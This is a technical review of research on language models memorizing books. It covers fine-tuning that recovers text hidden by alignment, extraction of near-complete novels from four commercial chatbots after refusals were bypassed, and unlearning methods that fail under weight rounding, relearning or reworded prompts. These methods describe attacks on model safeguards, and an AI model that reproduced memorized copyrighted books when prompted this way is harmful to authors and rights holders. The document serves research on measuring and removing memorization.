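The first row shows that at least one book was in the weights nearly whole when pretraining ended. Liu and colleagues report stretches of up to 2,680 words from the base model. That is several times the length of an excerpt, so the longest stretch was probably a block that a program pieced together from many outputs. Short chance matches can also join into a block. DeepSeek's longest run from *The Girl on the Train* was 24 words, but its longest block was 80. Such matches are very unlikely to cover 2,680 words without a gap.

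Instruction tuning then cut the scores to a level an auditor could easily mistake for chance. The lower end of the range almost equals the 11.1 percent that fine-tuned models scored against unrelated books.

A model can score low at this stage without having lost any memorized text or refused the request. The prompt asked for an imitation, and the chat model may have written one, as GPT-4o did. The fine-tuning examples taught the models to treat the prompt as a request for the author's own text, which was the correct answer in every example.

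The third row matters most because, as with GPT-3.5, the fine-tuning examples can't have supplied the wording of other texts. Any long passage that the fine-tuned model recited was therefore already in the chat model's weights when that model scored between 10.5 and 24.5 percent. The lowest score after fine-tuning was twice the highest score before it. Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment "hides memorization rather than removing it".

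This is stronger evidence than the comparison of ChatGPT with its instruct counterpart, because these models are known to share their pretraining. It also addresses the concern that fine-tuning raises the score only by making a model write more like a novelist. Two of the test books were French novels, and they showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on English text alone. English examples might make a model's writing more literary, but they could hardly teach it a particular French writer's phrases.

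For the least memorized book in the Llama test, much of the apparent recovery could still be ordinary phrases. The lowest score after fine-tuning, 49.7 percent, is within the range that models can reach with almost no long copying. GPT-4o scored 47.2 percent on *The Client* without copying more than 20 words in a row, and DeepSeek scored even higher on *The Girl on the Train*.

Llama's highest score, 80.3 percent, is stronger evidence of memorization. Across the other three models, 13 combinations of book and model scored above 70 percent, and each included a run of at least 165 words in a single output and at least 179 separate runs of more than 20 words. Llama would have to behave very differently from those models to reach 80 percent without reciting long passages. At the top of the range, then, the text was clearly in the chat model's weights, and instruction tuning had only suppressed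 it.

Recovery was also incomplete. The highest score after fine-tuning was about 12 points below the highest base score, though the gap for a particular book could be larger or smaller because the figures are ranges. Liu and colleagues say they recovered most of the memorization, which seems fair for the highest-scoring books.

Instruction tuning may have erased the text that didn't come back, or fine-tuning on Murakami may have failed to bring it out or even damaged it, since further training can make a model forget. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities. The same uncertainty arose with Llama 2-Chat 70B, and the Llama 3.1 result somewhat supports the suspicion that a stronger method would have recovered more from that model, although the two results use different measures.

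The comparison would be much more informative if it included a novel published after Llama's training data ended, measured at the same three stages. If the fine-tuned model covered 45 percent of that novel, a score of 49.7 percent would be little evidence of memorization. If it covered 15 percent, nearly all of the recovery would be real. The new novel would also show how much of the fall after instruction tuning came from the change in writing style.

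Liu and colleagues have not released their fine-tuned weights, the extracted text or the fine-tuning datasets, so other researchers would have to redo the fine-tuning to check these results. They can do this for GPT-4o only until OpenAI's fine-tuning service closes. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiment on the public weights of Llama and DeepSeek.

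## Books extracted from four commercial chatbots

The fine-tuning experiments recovered books from models that researchers had first altered. In August and September 2025, a team from Stanford and Yale tried to extract whole books from four commercial models without changing their weights. The results are easier to interpret if we know how much of a book a large model stores. The best evidence on this comes from open-weight models that only continue text, because they don't refuse requests.

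### How much of a book a model stores

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models for memorized text from 200 books. All the books came from Books3, the pirated collection that Meta used to train its Llama models. Half were a random sample, and the other half included famous novels, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

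The researchers moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For each window, they calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would continue with exactly the next 50. They calculated this from the token probabilities, without generating any text. A window counted as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001.

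A book's coverage is then the share of its characters that lie in at least one continuation whose probability reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{L}\,\Bigl|\bigcup_{z:\;p_z\ge\tau}\text{span}(z)\Bigr|$$

Here $L$ is the length of the book in characters, $p_z$ is the probability for window $z$, and $\text{span}(z)$ is the set of character positions that the window's last 50 tokens occupy. Overlapping windows don't count twice.

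For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the first novel in the series, three models that had all trained on Books3 gave very different results:

| Model | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Large models generally store more than small ones, and newer Llama models usually store more than older ones of similar size. But models of about the same size can still differ widely. At the 0.1 percent threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B covered 3.9 and 5.8 percent. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen haven't said whether they used Books3, but Cooper and colleagues found similar gaps for books that all the models had very probably trained on.

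Memorization varied as much between books as between models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, but its coverage of most of the 200 books was under 2 percent. Coverage of *Sandman Slim* stayed below 0.4 percent in every model. Llama 3.1 70B would have completed about 0.6 percent of passages picked at random from Books3. Companies defending copyright suits often cite averages like this to argue that memorization is a rare fault. The averages are correct, but an author can't use them to find out how much of one book a model has memorized.

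To check for false positives, the researchers ran the same procedure on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training cutoff. In the one they describe most fully, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations counted as extracted. No other passage had a probability above $10^{-15}$, a trillionth of the threshold, even with prompts of up to 800 tokens from the book.

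Longer prompts extracted more text from books the model had trained on. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. A tester who used only short prompts would therefore have missed most of the memorized text, even in a model that never refuses.

Coverage is measured one passage at a time, by prompting the model with the real text that comes before each passage. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a copy of *Harry Potter* from the book's first few words, and the copy scored 0.992 out of 1 for similarity to the original.

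### Four commercial models and 13 books

Nobody outside the companies can calculate coverage for a commercial chatbot, because users typically can't see the token probabilities. Researchers have to collect the model's output and count how much of it is copied.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, tried to extract 13 books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States. They chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the results can't be extended to ordinary books.

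Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied when the researchers asked for the text directly, but the researchers first had to get past refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. In the main experiments, they supplied only a short passage from the opening of each book, so any long match after that passage must have come from the model's weights.

### Near-verbatim recall

A model that writes out thousands of words will make small mistakes, so an exact match of the whole output is too strict a test. Very short matches are too lenient, as the dispute over five-word runs showed. Ahmed and colleagues therefore calculated a score called near-verbatim recall:

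1. A program removes differences in capitals, quotation marks and similar details, then finds the runs of words that the output and the book share in the same order.
2. It joins runs that are at most two words apart and discards any result with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. It joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. It adds up the matching words in the surviving blocks and divides by the number of words in the book.

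The score is $m/|B|$, where $m$ is the number of matching words and $|B|$ is the length of the book. Words inside the gaps don't count. In one passage of *Frankenstein*, the program joined six runs into a block that spanned 150 words of the novel and counted 141 of them.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* puts the usual standard for extraction, 50 tokens, at about 37 words. A block of 100 nearly consecutive words is far longer than common phrases could produce. But the score is zero for a perfect 90-word quotation with nothing else copied nearby, and the program may also miss passages that the model reproduces in the wrong order.

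### What came out

These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Words the model wrote | Longest block (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 78,422 | 6,658 | \$119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 75,935 | 9,070 | \$2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 72,078 | 6,337 | \$8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 4,315 | 821 | \$1.37 |

The scores in the paper's appendix are slightly lower, at 92.3, 74.0, 69.0 and 3.9 percent, possibly because the Books3 copy of the novel ends with the first chapter of the second book, which would make the book longer and the score lower. The difference doesn't affect any conclusion here.

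Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced over 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are out of copyright. But the high scores for Gemini and Grok on *Harry Potter* were exceptional. Their next best results were for *The Great Gatsby*, at 9.4 and 14.8 percent. These are the scores for some of the other books:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
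|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words. The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word* wrongly reports in a chart caption that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced nearly all of the book. Each reproduced a few hundred words at most, and the caption seems to confuse the bars for missing text with bars for extracted text.

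As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel by Gareth Brown released digitally on 31 July 2025, at least six months after the training data of all four models ended. None of the models produced even a rough match for the text that follows the opening, so the researchers did not run the rest of the test on it.

The result was the same for Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, which came out in 2012 and is in Books3. The control shows that the models don't pass the first stage by luck or good guessing. It doesn't help to interpret a failure, because a book that no model could have seen and a book that was available for training both failed.

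### Why the scores can't rank the models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-verbatim recall in the *Harry Potter* table is about 24 times GPT-4.1's, but this doesn't show that it memorized 24 times as much of the novel. Recall depends on both how much of the book is in the weights and how much of that gets past the model's refusals and the company's filters, and the test can't separate the two.

Suppose one model has memorized all of a 100,000-word novel but refuses to continue after 4,000 words, while another has memorized only the first 4,000 words and makes up the rest without refusing. Both score 4 percent. Switching off refusals could raise the first model's score to 100 percent but wouldn't change the second's.

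The researchers' choices also affected the scores. They used different settings for each model and generally reported the run that extracted the most. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they chose the settings that worked best on the first *Harry Potter* novel and applied them to every other book, although other settings did better on some of those. This probably exaggerates the contrast between that novel and the rest.

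The researchers also limited the number of requests per run. Claude reached the limit on *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* after writing 96,703 words, less than half the length of the book. Almost three quarters of those words counted as copied, so the score of 35.6 percent may depend heavily on the request limit. Some Grok 3 runs ended because xAI's server returned an error, and Google's recitation filter interrupted Gemini in early trials.

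A run can also fail when the model stops following the book. Claude wrote over 100,000 words in response to the opening of *Beloved*, and fewer than 2,000 of them matched the book. Once a model departs from the text, it continues from its own invented sentences and may never get a suitable prompt for a memorized passage 50 pages later. The *Beloved* result for Llama 3.1 70B shows how much the preceding text can matter.

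Ahmed and colleagues say their results don't show that one model memorizes more than another or resists extraction better. But a model that writes out 95 percent of *1984* has memorized the book, and alignment training hasn't removed the text. The low scores are harder to interpret, and GPT-4.1's is the best example.

### GPT-4.1 and the first chapter

GPT-4.1 reproduced part of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, output a message that this was the end of Chapter One, and then refused to continue. The same thing happened with the other books. In the main experiments, all the text the researchers extracted from GPT-4.1 came from first chapters.

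Before it stopped, GPT-4.1 reproduced the novel about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did. Of its 4,315 words, 74 percent counted as copied, compared with 80 percent for Gemini, 79 percent for Grok and 97 percent for Claude. On *1984*, GPT-4.1's share was 71 percent, compared with 44 percent for Grok and 20 percent for Gemini. Its run on *The Hunger Games* ended after 132 words, 108 of which matched the book. These runs ended while GPT-4.1 was still reciting, which suggests that its score was limited by the refusal rather than by what its weights had stored.

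The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4.1 because the other three models wrote much more. The opening of a famous novel appears on many more web pages than the middle, so a model is more likely to have memorized the opening. Scoring only the first chapter for all four models would be fairer.

There are other signs that GPT-4.1 had stored more text than it output. The researchers extracted more from it in a more intensive experiment that also started from later chapters. It also sometimes fulfilled a request that it had previously refused. In an early trial with the ChatGPT web application, they obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby*, which they couldn't reliably do through OpenAI's API. The application may have been running a different model, so this is weaker evidence.

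GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, copied very little text until Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it. It then reproduced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*, compared with 108 from GPT-4.1. If the two models had much the same pretraining data, GPT-4.1 has probably memorized long passages of that novel too.

OpenAI hasn't said how much data the models share, and the Llama results show that two models can store very different amounts of the same book. The 4 percent figure probably understates how much of *Harry Potter* GPT-4.1 had memorized, but the evidence doesn't show whether the true figure is 10 percent or 90 percent.

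Paraphrase is just as hard to interpret. Given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene in which the right character, Ser Waymar, fights the right enemies in the snow, but not in George R.R. Martin's words. The model could have learned the plot from summaries and reviews, or it could have memorized the chapter and learned in alignment training to retell it in other words, as the chat version of Llama 3.1 405B seems to have done with some books.

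### What it cost

The prices in the table understate what extraction cost. The \$2.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers one run, with settings the researchers had already worked out. All their Gemini runs on that novel cost \$171.26 in total. Claude runs were expensive even when they recovered little text, because each request included the text so far. The most expensive, on *Beloved*, cost \$189.20 and recovered 2 percent of the book.

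Paying \$120 for a slightly faulty copy of a novel makes little sense when any bookshop sells it. Cooper and colleagues had made the same point about their much cheaper experiments on open models, noting that there are easier ways to pirate a book. Cost matters for judging how realistic an attack is, and *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* criticises the fine-tuning study for not reporting it. It matters less for deciding what the weights contain, because an extracted copy of *1984* is equally good evidence however much it cost to produce.

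### Disclosure and what has happened since

The experiments ended in mid-September 2025, and the researchers disclosed their results to the developers before the paper appeared in January 2026. They cite the policy of Project Zero, Google's security research team, which normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public.

None of the four companies seems to have published its own measurements in response. In 2023, before the study, Google told the US Copyright Office that "there is no copy of the training data" in the model itself. *AIs can generate near-verbatim copies of novels from training data*, a news report from February 2026, contrasted this statement with the new results. It also quoted Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye of Imperial College London, who said there was growing evidence that memorization is "a bigger thing than previously believed". Google's statement, like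 the similar one about Copilot's models, is true in the sense that the model doesn't store the training data as text files, but a broader claim that it holds no copy in any form is hard to reconcile with the 9,070-word block of *Harry Potter* extracted from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These findings have little independent confirmation. Cooper helped lead both the study of open models and the study of commercial models, and in July 2026 Lemley and Cooper still cited the commercial study as an unpublished manuscript. According to The Decoder, a Carnegie Mellon team used a method called RECAP to reconstruct copyrighted text, and tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude 3.7 model, among others. No one seems to have replicated the findings on models released in 2026.

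Anyone who repeats the experiment will face the same ambiguity, because a much lower score for Gemini 2.5 Pro on *Harry Potter* could simply mean that Google had improved its filter.

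## Unlearning methods that claim to delete text, and the checks they failed

Refusals and filters control what a chatbot outputs, but the book experiments show how much text can remain in the model's weights. A developer who wants the text gone has to change the weights specifically to remove it. Retraining the model without the text would work, but pretraining is far too expensive to repeat whenever an author complains. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting a finished model.

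The developer supplies a *forget set* of text to delete and usually a *retain set*, a sample of text that the model should still handle well. Unlike training a model to refuse, unlearning aims to remove the text.

### What the methods do to the weights

In ordinary training, a program measures how badly the model predicts a passage and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that improves the prediction. Gradient ascent shifts them the opposite way. Let $L_f$ be the loss on the forget set, which is the average of $-\log P$ over its tokens, $\theta$ the weights and $\eta$ the step size. Each update is then

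$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta),$$

and the correct tokens become a little less likely each time.

This procedure has no natural stopping point and does nothing to protect the rest of the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied plain gradient ascent to a model that had memorized news articles. The model stopped reproducing the articles, but it also scored zero on questions about articles it was supposed to keep. Developers therefore usually use a method called gradient difference, which minimises a combined loss, $-L_f + \alpha L_r$, where $L_r$ is the loss on the retain set and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

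Negative preference optimization (NPO) borrows from the part of alignment training that uses people's preferences between answers. It treats the forget set as rejected answers and lowers their probability below what the original model gave them.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model to push its activations at a chosen layer towards a random direction when it processes forget-set text, so later layers receive noise instead of the passage's context. On other text, training keeps the activations close to the original model's. *Forget What Comes Next*, a 2026 paper, proposes a method based on statistical independence and relates its objective to RMU and to exact memorization, a measure of how much forgotten text a model can still reproduce.

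These methods all do more than teach the model to refuse, because they disturb the probabilities or internal states that recitation depends on. But developers normally stop when the text no longer comes out in their own tests, which can happen long before the weights resemble those of a reference model.

### Prompts that differ by a word

The simplest check is to change the prompt slightly. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) took passages that GPT-Neo 125M, the smallest model in its family, had memorized from its pretraining data. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly. To stop this, they applied three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, fine-tuning of a small subset of the weights, and pruning, which switches off selected neurons.

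They then made about 1,000 variants of each prompt. Some started later in the passage or ran up to 20 tokens further into it. In others, ChatGPT had replaced a word with a similar one. The table gives the average length of the longest exact match, in tokens, and for the variants it counts the best result from all of them:

| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Prompts with a word replaced |
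|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Fine-tuning a few weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and the limited fine-tuning, the share of passages reproduced in full rose from 22 to 56 percent. Pruning did better, but the pruned model often answered the variants with repetitive nonsense.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the methods because a thousand prompts give more chances than one, and the shifted prompts that run into the passage contain part of the answer. But the prompts with a replaced word contain none of it, and they worked nearly as well. If a model no longer stored the passage, trying more prompts would not produce a 50-token exact match unless the passage was easy to guess.

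*Scrub It Out!* (2025), which studies unlearning in code models, counts a string as memorized if it is the model's most likely continuation of the text that preceded it in the training data. Under this definition, a model could count as having unlearned a string but still output it when one word of that preceding text is changed.

Huang and colleagues also looked into why the text survives. They took Pythia models, an open family, and continued training two copies of each on the original data. They added 100 passages published after the original dataset's cutoff to one copy's training data, which left the other as a true reference model. The reference model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorized passages without having been trained on them.

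Huang and colleagues then copied internal states from the model that had seen the passages into the reference model, which hadn't. The copied states could make the reference model produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the reference model's own components did the computation at that layer. They conclude that a model partly reconstructs a memorized passage using its general ability to write, so there is no separate store for developers to delete.

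### Rounding the weights

People who run a model on a small machine often quantize it first, which means rounding its weights so that each takes, for example, 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. Zhang and colleagues found that quantization can undo unlearning.

The experiments used MUSE, a benchmark with two collections of text, BBC news articles and the *Harry Potter* novels. For the novels, the retain set (the text a model should still know after unlearning) is fan-written wiki pages about the same stories. The experimenters fine-tuned one model on both the novels and the wiki pages, then tried to make it unlearn the novels. They also fine-tuned a reference model on only the wiki pages.

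The verbatim score gives the model the start of a passage and measures how much of the true continuation appears in its output, in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 100. A separate score measures answers to factual questions about the novels. These are the results before and after rounding to 4 bits:

| Model | Verbatim | Verbatim, 4-bit | Facts | Facts, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
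| Reference, never trained on them | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.0 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent, matching the original on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.4 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 31.9 |
| NPO, matching the original on the retain set | 12.4 | 70.9 | 13.7 | 34.2 |

NPO seemed to have erased the novels almost perfectly, with a memorization score of 0.4, but rounding the model's weights brought the score back up to 66.0. Rounding uses no data about the novels and left the reference model's score at about 14, so the text must still have been in the unlearned model's weights.

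Averaged over both collections, models unlearned with some protection for the retain set kept 21 percent of the targeted material at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit rounding. Plain gradient ascent left none of it, even after rounding, but only because it had wrecked the model. Two more sophisticated rounding methods gave similar results on the news articles. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

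The verbatim scores are better evidence than the factual ones here. The original and reference models differ by about 72 points on verbatim text but only about 13 on facts, because the wiki pages contain many of the same facts. The scores of zero are also suspicious, since the reference model scored 14.3 without ever training on the novels. A score well below the reference model's shows that the developer has trained the model to avoid the text, which a model that never saw the text would not do. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, still treats a lower verbatim score as stronger protection.

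### Why rounding undoes the update

The program that rounds a group of weights to $N$ bits computes a step size $\Delta$ from the largest weight in the group and moves every weight to the nearest multiple of that step:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the largest weight is 200. The step is then 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes one weight in that group from 30 to 33:

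1. At full precision, the model uses 33, and the change helps to suppress the text.
2. At 4 bits, 33 divided by 25 is 1.32, which rounds to 1, so the stored weight is 25.
3. The original 30 divided by 25 is 1.2, which also rounds to 1. The stored weight is 25 again, and the change has vanished.
4. At 8 bits, 30 becomes 29.7 and 33 becomes 32.8, so most of the change survives.

A change to a weight survives 4-bit rounding only if it moves the weight past a midpoint between two multiples of 25, such as 37.5. If the weights are spread evenly, a shift of 3 does this for about 3 in 25 of them, or 12 percent, and rounding turns that shift into a jump of 25. The other 88 percent round to the same value they would have had without unlearning.

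Unlearning changes a model's weights only slightly because developers want to keep the model useful. The benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues examined use learning rates of at most $10^{-5}$, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, at least thirty times as high. If small changes are the problem, larger ones should survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate and updating only the parts of the model that the forget set affected most. With these changes, NPO with retain-set training scored zero on verbatim text both before and after rounding, and two other methods stayed at 16 to 18.

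In some cases it made the model worse at other tasks. With gradient ascent and retain-set training, the model's score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 on a truthfulness test and from 6.7 to zero on general factual questions. The results also depended heavily on the settings. A rounded copy that no longer recites the text is still an improvement, but fine-tuning might bring the text back.

### Relearning from related text

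Fine-tuning on other material restored chat models' ability to reproduce books, and it also restores memorized text after unlearning. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it had memorized the text, then used unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to suppress it. They then fine-tuned the model again on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, which a GPT model had written and which included none of the excerpt's text.

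Hu and colleagues tested 15 passages of 80 words by giving the models the first half of each. The relearned models reproduced much more of the second halves than the unlearned ones, especially after gradient ascent and NPO. Fifteen passages is a small sample, and average overlap with the original text can rise simply because a damaged model starts writing normal English again. But the relearned model also wrote some of Rowling's own words, which it couldn't have learned from the list of facts about three characters used for relearning.

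A more artificial experiment shows how this could happen. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on long strings of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, and unlearned the strings until the model never produced that pair. Then they retrained it on the same strings cut off at "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared straight after it. These are the shares of 100 test prompts on which the model produced the pair, depending on how often the pair occurred in the original text:

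| Retraining steps | 7 occurrences | 5 occurrences | 3 occurrences | 1 occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 | 48% | 17% | 1% | 0% |
| 17 | 100% | 97% | 23% | 0% |

Unlearning had lowered the probability of each name given the preceding text, but it had not removed the link from "Anthony" to "Mark", so making the first name likely again made the second likely too. A passage contains many such links in sequence. In the last column, a pair that appeared once never came back, so unlearning may work better on text the model has rarely seen.

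Retraining worked best when the text resembled the original. English text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back every time, lists of women's names did so 20 percent of the time, and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" or plain gibberish did so 9 percent of the time. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that syntax drives such failures. If so, a tester who chooses retraining text only by subject could miss memorized text that retraining on similarly structured sentences would recover.

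RMU resisted retraining better than the other methods. After retraining, the model again answered multiple-choice questions on the unlearned subject, but Hu and colleagues couldn't get it to complete sentences effectively. Retraining worked much better when they knew which layer RMU had altered.

### A stricter test, with facts

Relearning tests always face the objection that the retraining taught the model the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed their test around it. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if the two share no mutual information,

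$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

which means that the weights would look no different, apart from random variation in training, if the answer had been the other year.

Since nobody can calculate this for a real model, they approximate it. They collect facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. Then they retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. Any improvement on those must come from the weights. They compare the result with the original model after the same retraining:

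$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method tested, including RMU and gradient difference. It stayed high even when the unlearning was strong enough to sharply reduce the model's performance on other material.

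The results were different when the researchers fine-tuned a model on random birthdays for invented people and then tried to remove them. Gradient difference and a method that trains on wrong answers each brought the recovery rate below 35 percent. That is about what guessing would give, since a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2 percent after the same retraining and the original model presumably scored close to 100. RMU's recovery rate was still high.

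Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a low recovery rate doesn't prove a method removed the facts. If the method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

### How far results about facts apply to passages

Deeb and Roger measured answers to multiple-choice questions, where the model has to get only one thing right, such as a year. To recite a 50-token passage, it has to get about 50 tokens right in a row. If unlearning cut the probability of each correct token from 0.98 to 0.7, a model choosing its most likely answer would still get the year right, but a model that samples its output would produce the whole passage with a probability of only $0.7^{50}$, or about $2\times10^{-8}$.

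Verbatim text is easier to disrupt than a fact, so recovering a fact doesn't show that a tester could recover a passage. But verbatim text also leaves a much clearer trace. If the model gave each correct token a probability of 0.7, the passage would still be about $10^{18}$ times likelier than under a reference model that gives each one 0.3.

The direct evidence on verbatim text is weaker than the evidence on facts. Huang and colleagues tested passages from pretraining, but on a very small model. Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues tested larger amounts of text or larger models, but they had planted the text by fine-tuning just before trying to remove it. The planted text still came back, even though the birthday result suggests that planted material is easier to remove than material from pretraining. That result may not hold for passages.

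### Training a fresh student

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first show how little a model's outputs reveal about what it has learned. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's output probabilities on both languages until their outputs were practically indistinguishable.

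When researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference model, which had never seen Korean. The bilingual model's visible behavior had matched the reference model's before this fine-tuning, but its weights still held a good deal of Korean. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained only on the reference model's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model did.

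That suggested a remedy. Lee and colleagues made a model unlearn Korean with ordinary methods such as gradient difference and RMU, which hide it, and then trained a new network, the student, from random weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs. This is distillation, which companies already use to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. The student relearned Korean far more slowly than the unlearned model had, and in some cases almost as slowly as the reference model. The approach also worked in arithmetic, for unlearning multiplication and division.

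The student starts with none of the old weights, so anything it knows has to come through the teacher's outputs. Training a student from scratch is expensive, and Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the old model to discard. Distillation then repairs the damaged model. A higher $\alpha$ made the model more resistant to relearning but took more computation. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation that retraining took.

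That saving is modest for a developer with a very large model. The approach also did less well on a more realistic test, which involved removing knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks from Google's Gemma 2 2B. The treated model resisted relearning better but lost nearly five points on a general knowledge benchmark, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled on too little data.

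They tested all of this by fine-tuning on the forgotten subject, which is a demanding check, but the subjects were a language, a skill and a body of knowledge. Verbatim passages are a natural next test. A fresh student should do well on them, with a possible exception. If the teacher still reproduces text from a novel after a slightly altered prompt, as GPT-Neo did, and the distillation data includes a review that quotes the novel, the student could learn the passage from the teacher's answers.

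### Cutting out the weights that recitation uses

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the parts of a model's weights that recitation uses and deleted them, instead of training the model away from particular texts. They chose which parts to delete using curvature, which measures how sharply the model's loss rises when its weights move in a given direction.

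A single memorized passage creates sharp curvature, because a small change in the right weights spoils the recitation. But each passage does so in its own direction. Averaged over many texts, these directions look almost flat, while directions that the model uses for nearly all text, such as those for grammar, stay curved. So the flat directions are where recitation should be. The method works like this:

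1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and record the inputs to selected weight matrices and the gradients at their outputs.
2. Use these records to estimate the average curvature and split each matrix into components, ordered from most to least curved.
3. Keep the most curved components until they account for 60 percent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

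They did this to three of the layers of OLMo 2 7B. They compared it with BalancedSubnet, which learns which individual weights to switch off from a list of memorized passages. One test set came from the training corpus and the other contained historical quotations that BalancedSubnet hadn't seen:

| Model | Training passages recited exactly | Unseen quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text (lower is better) |
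|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

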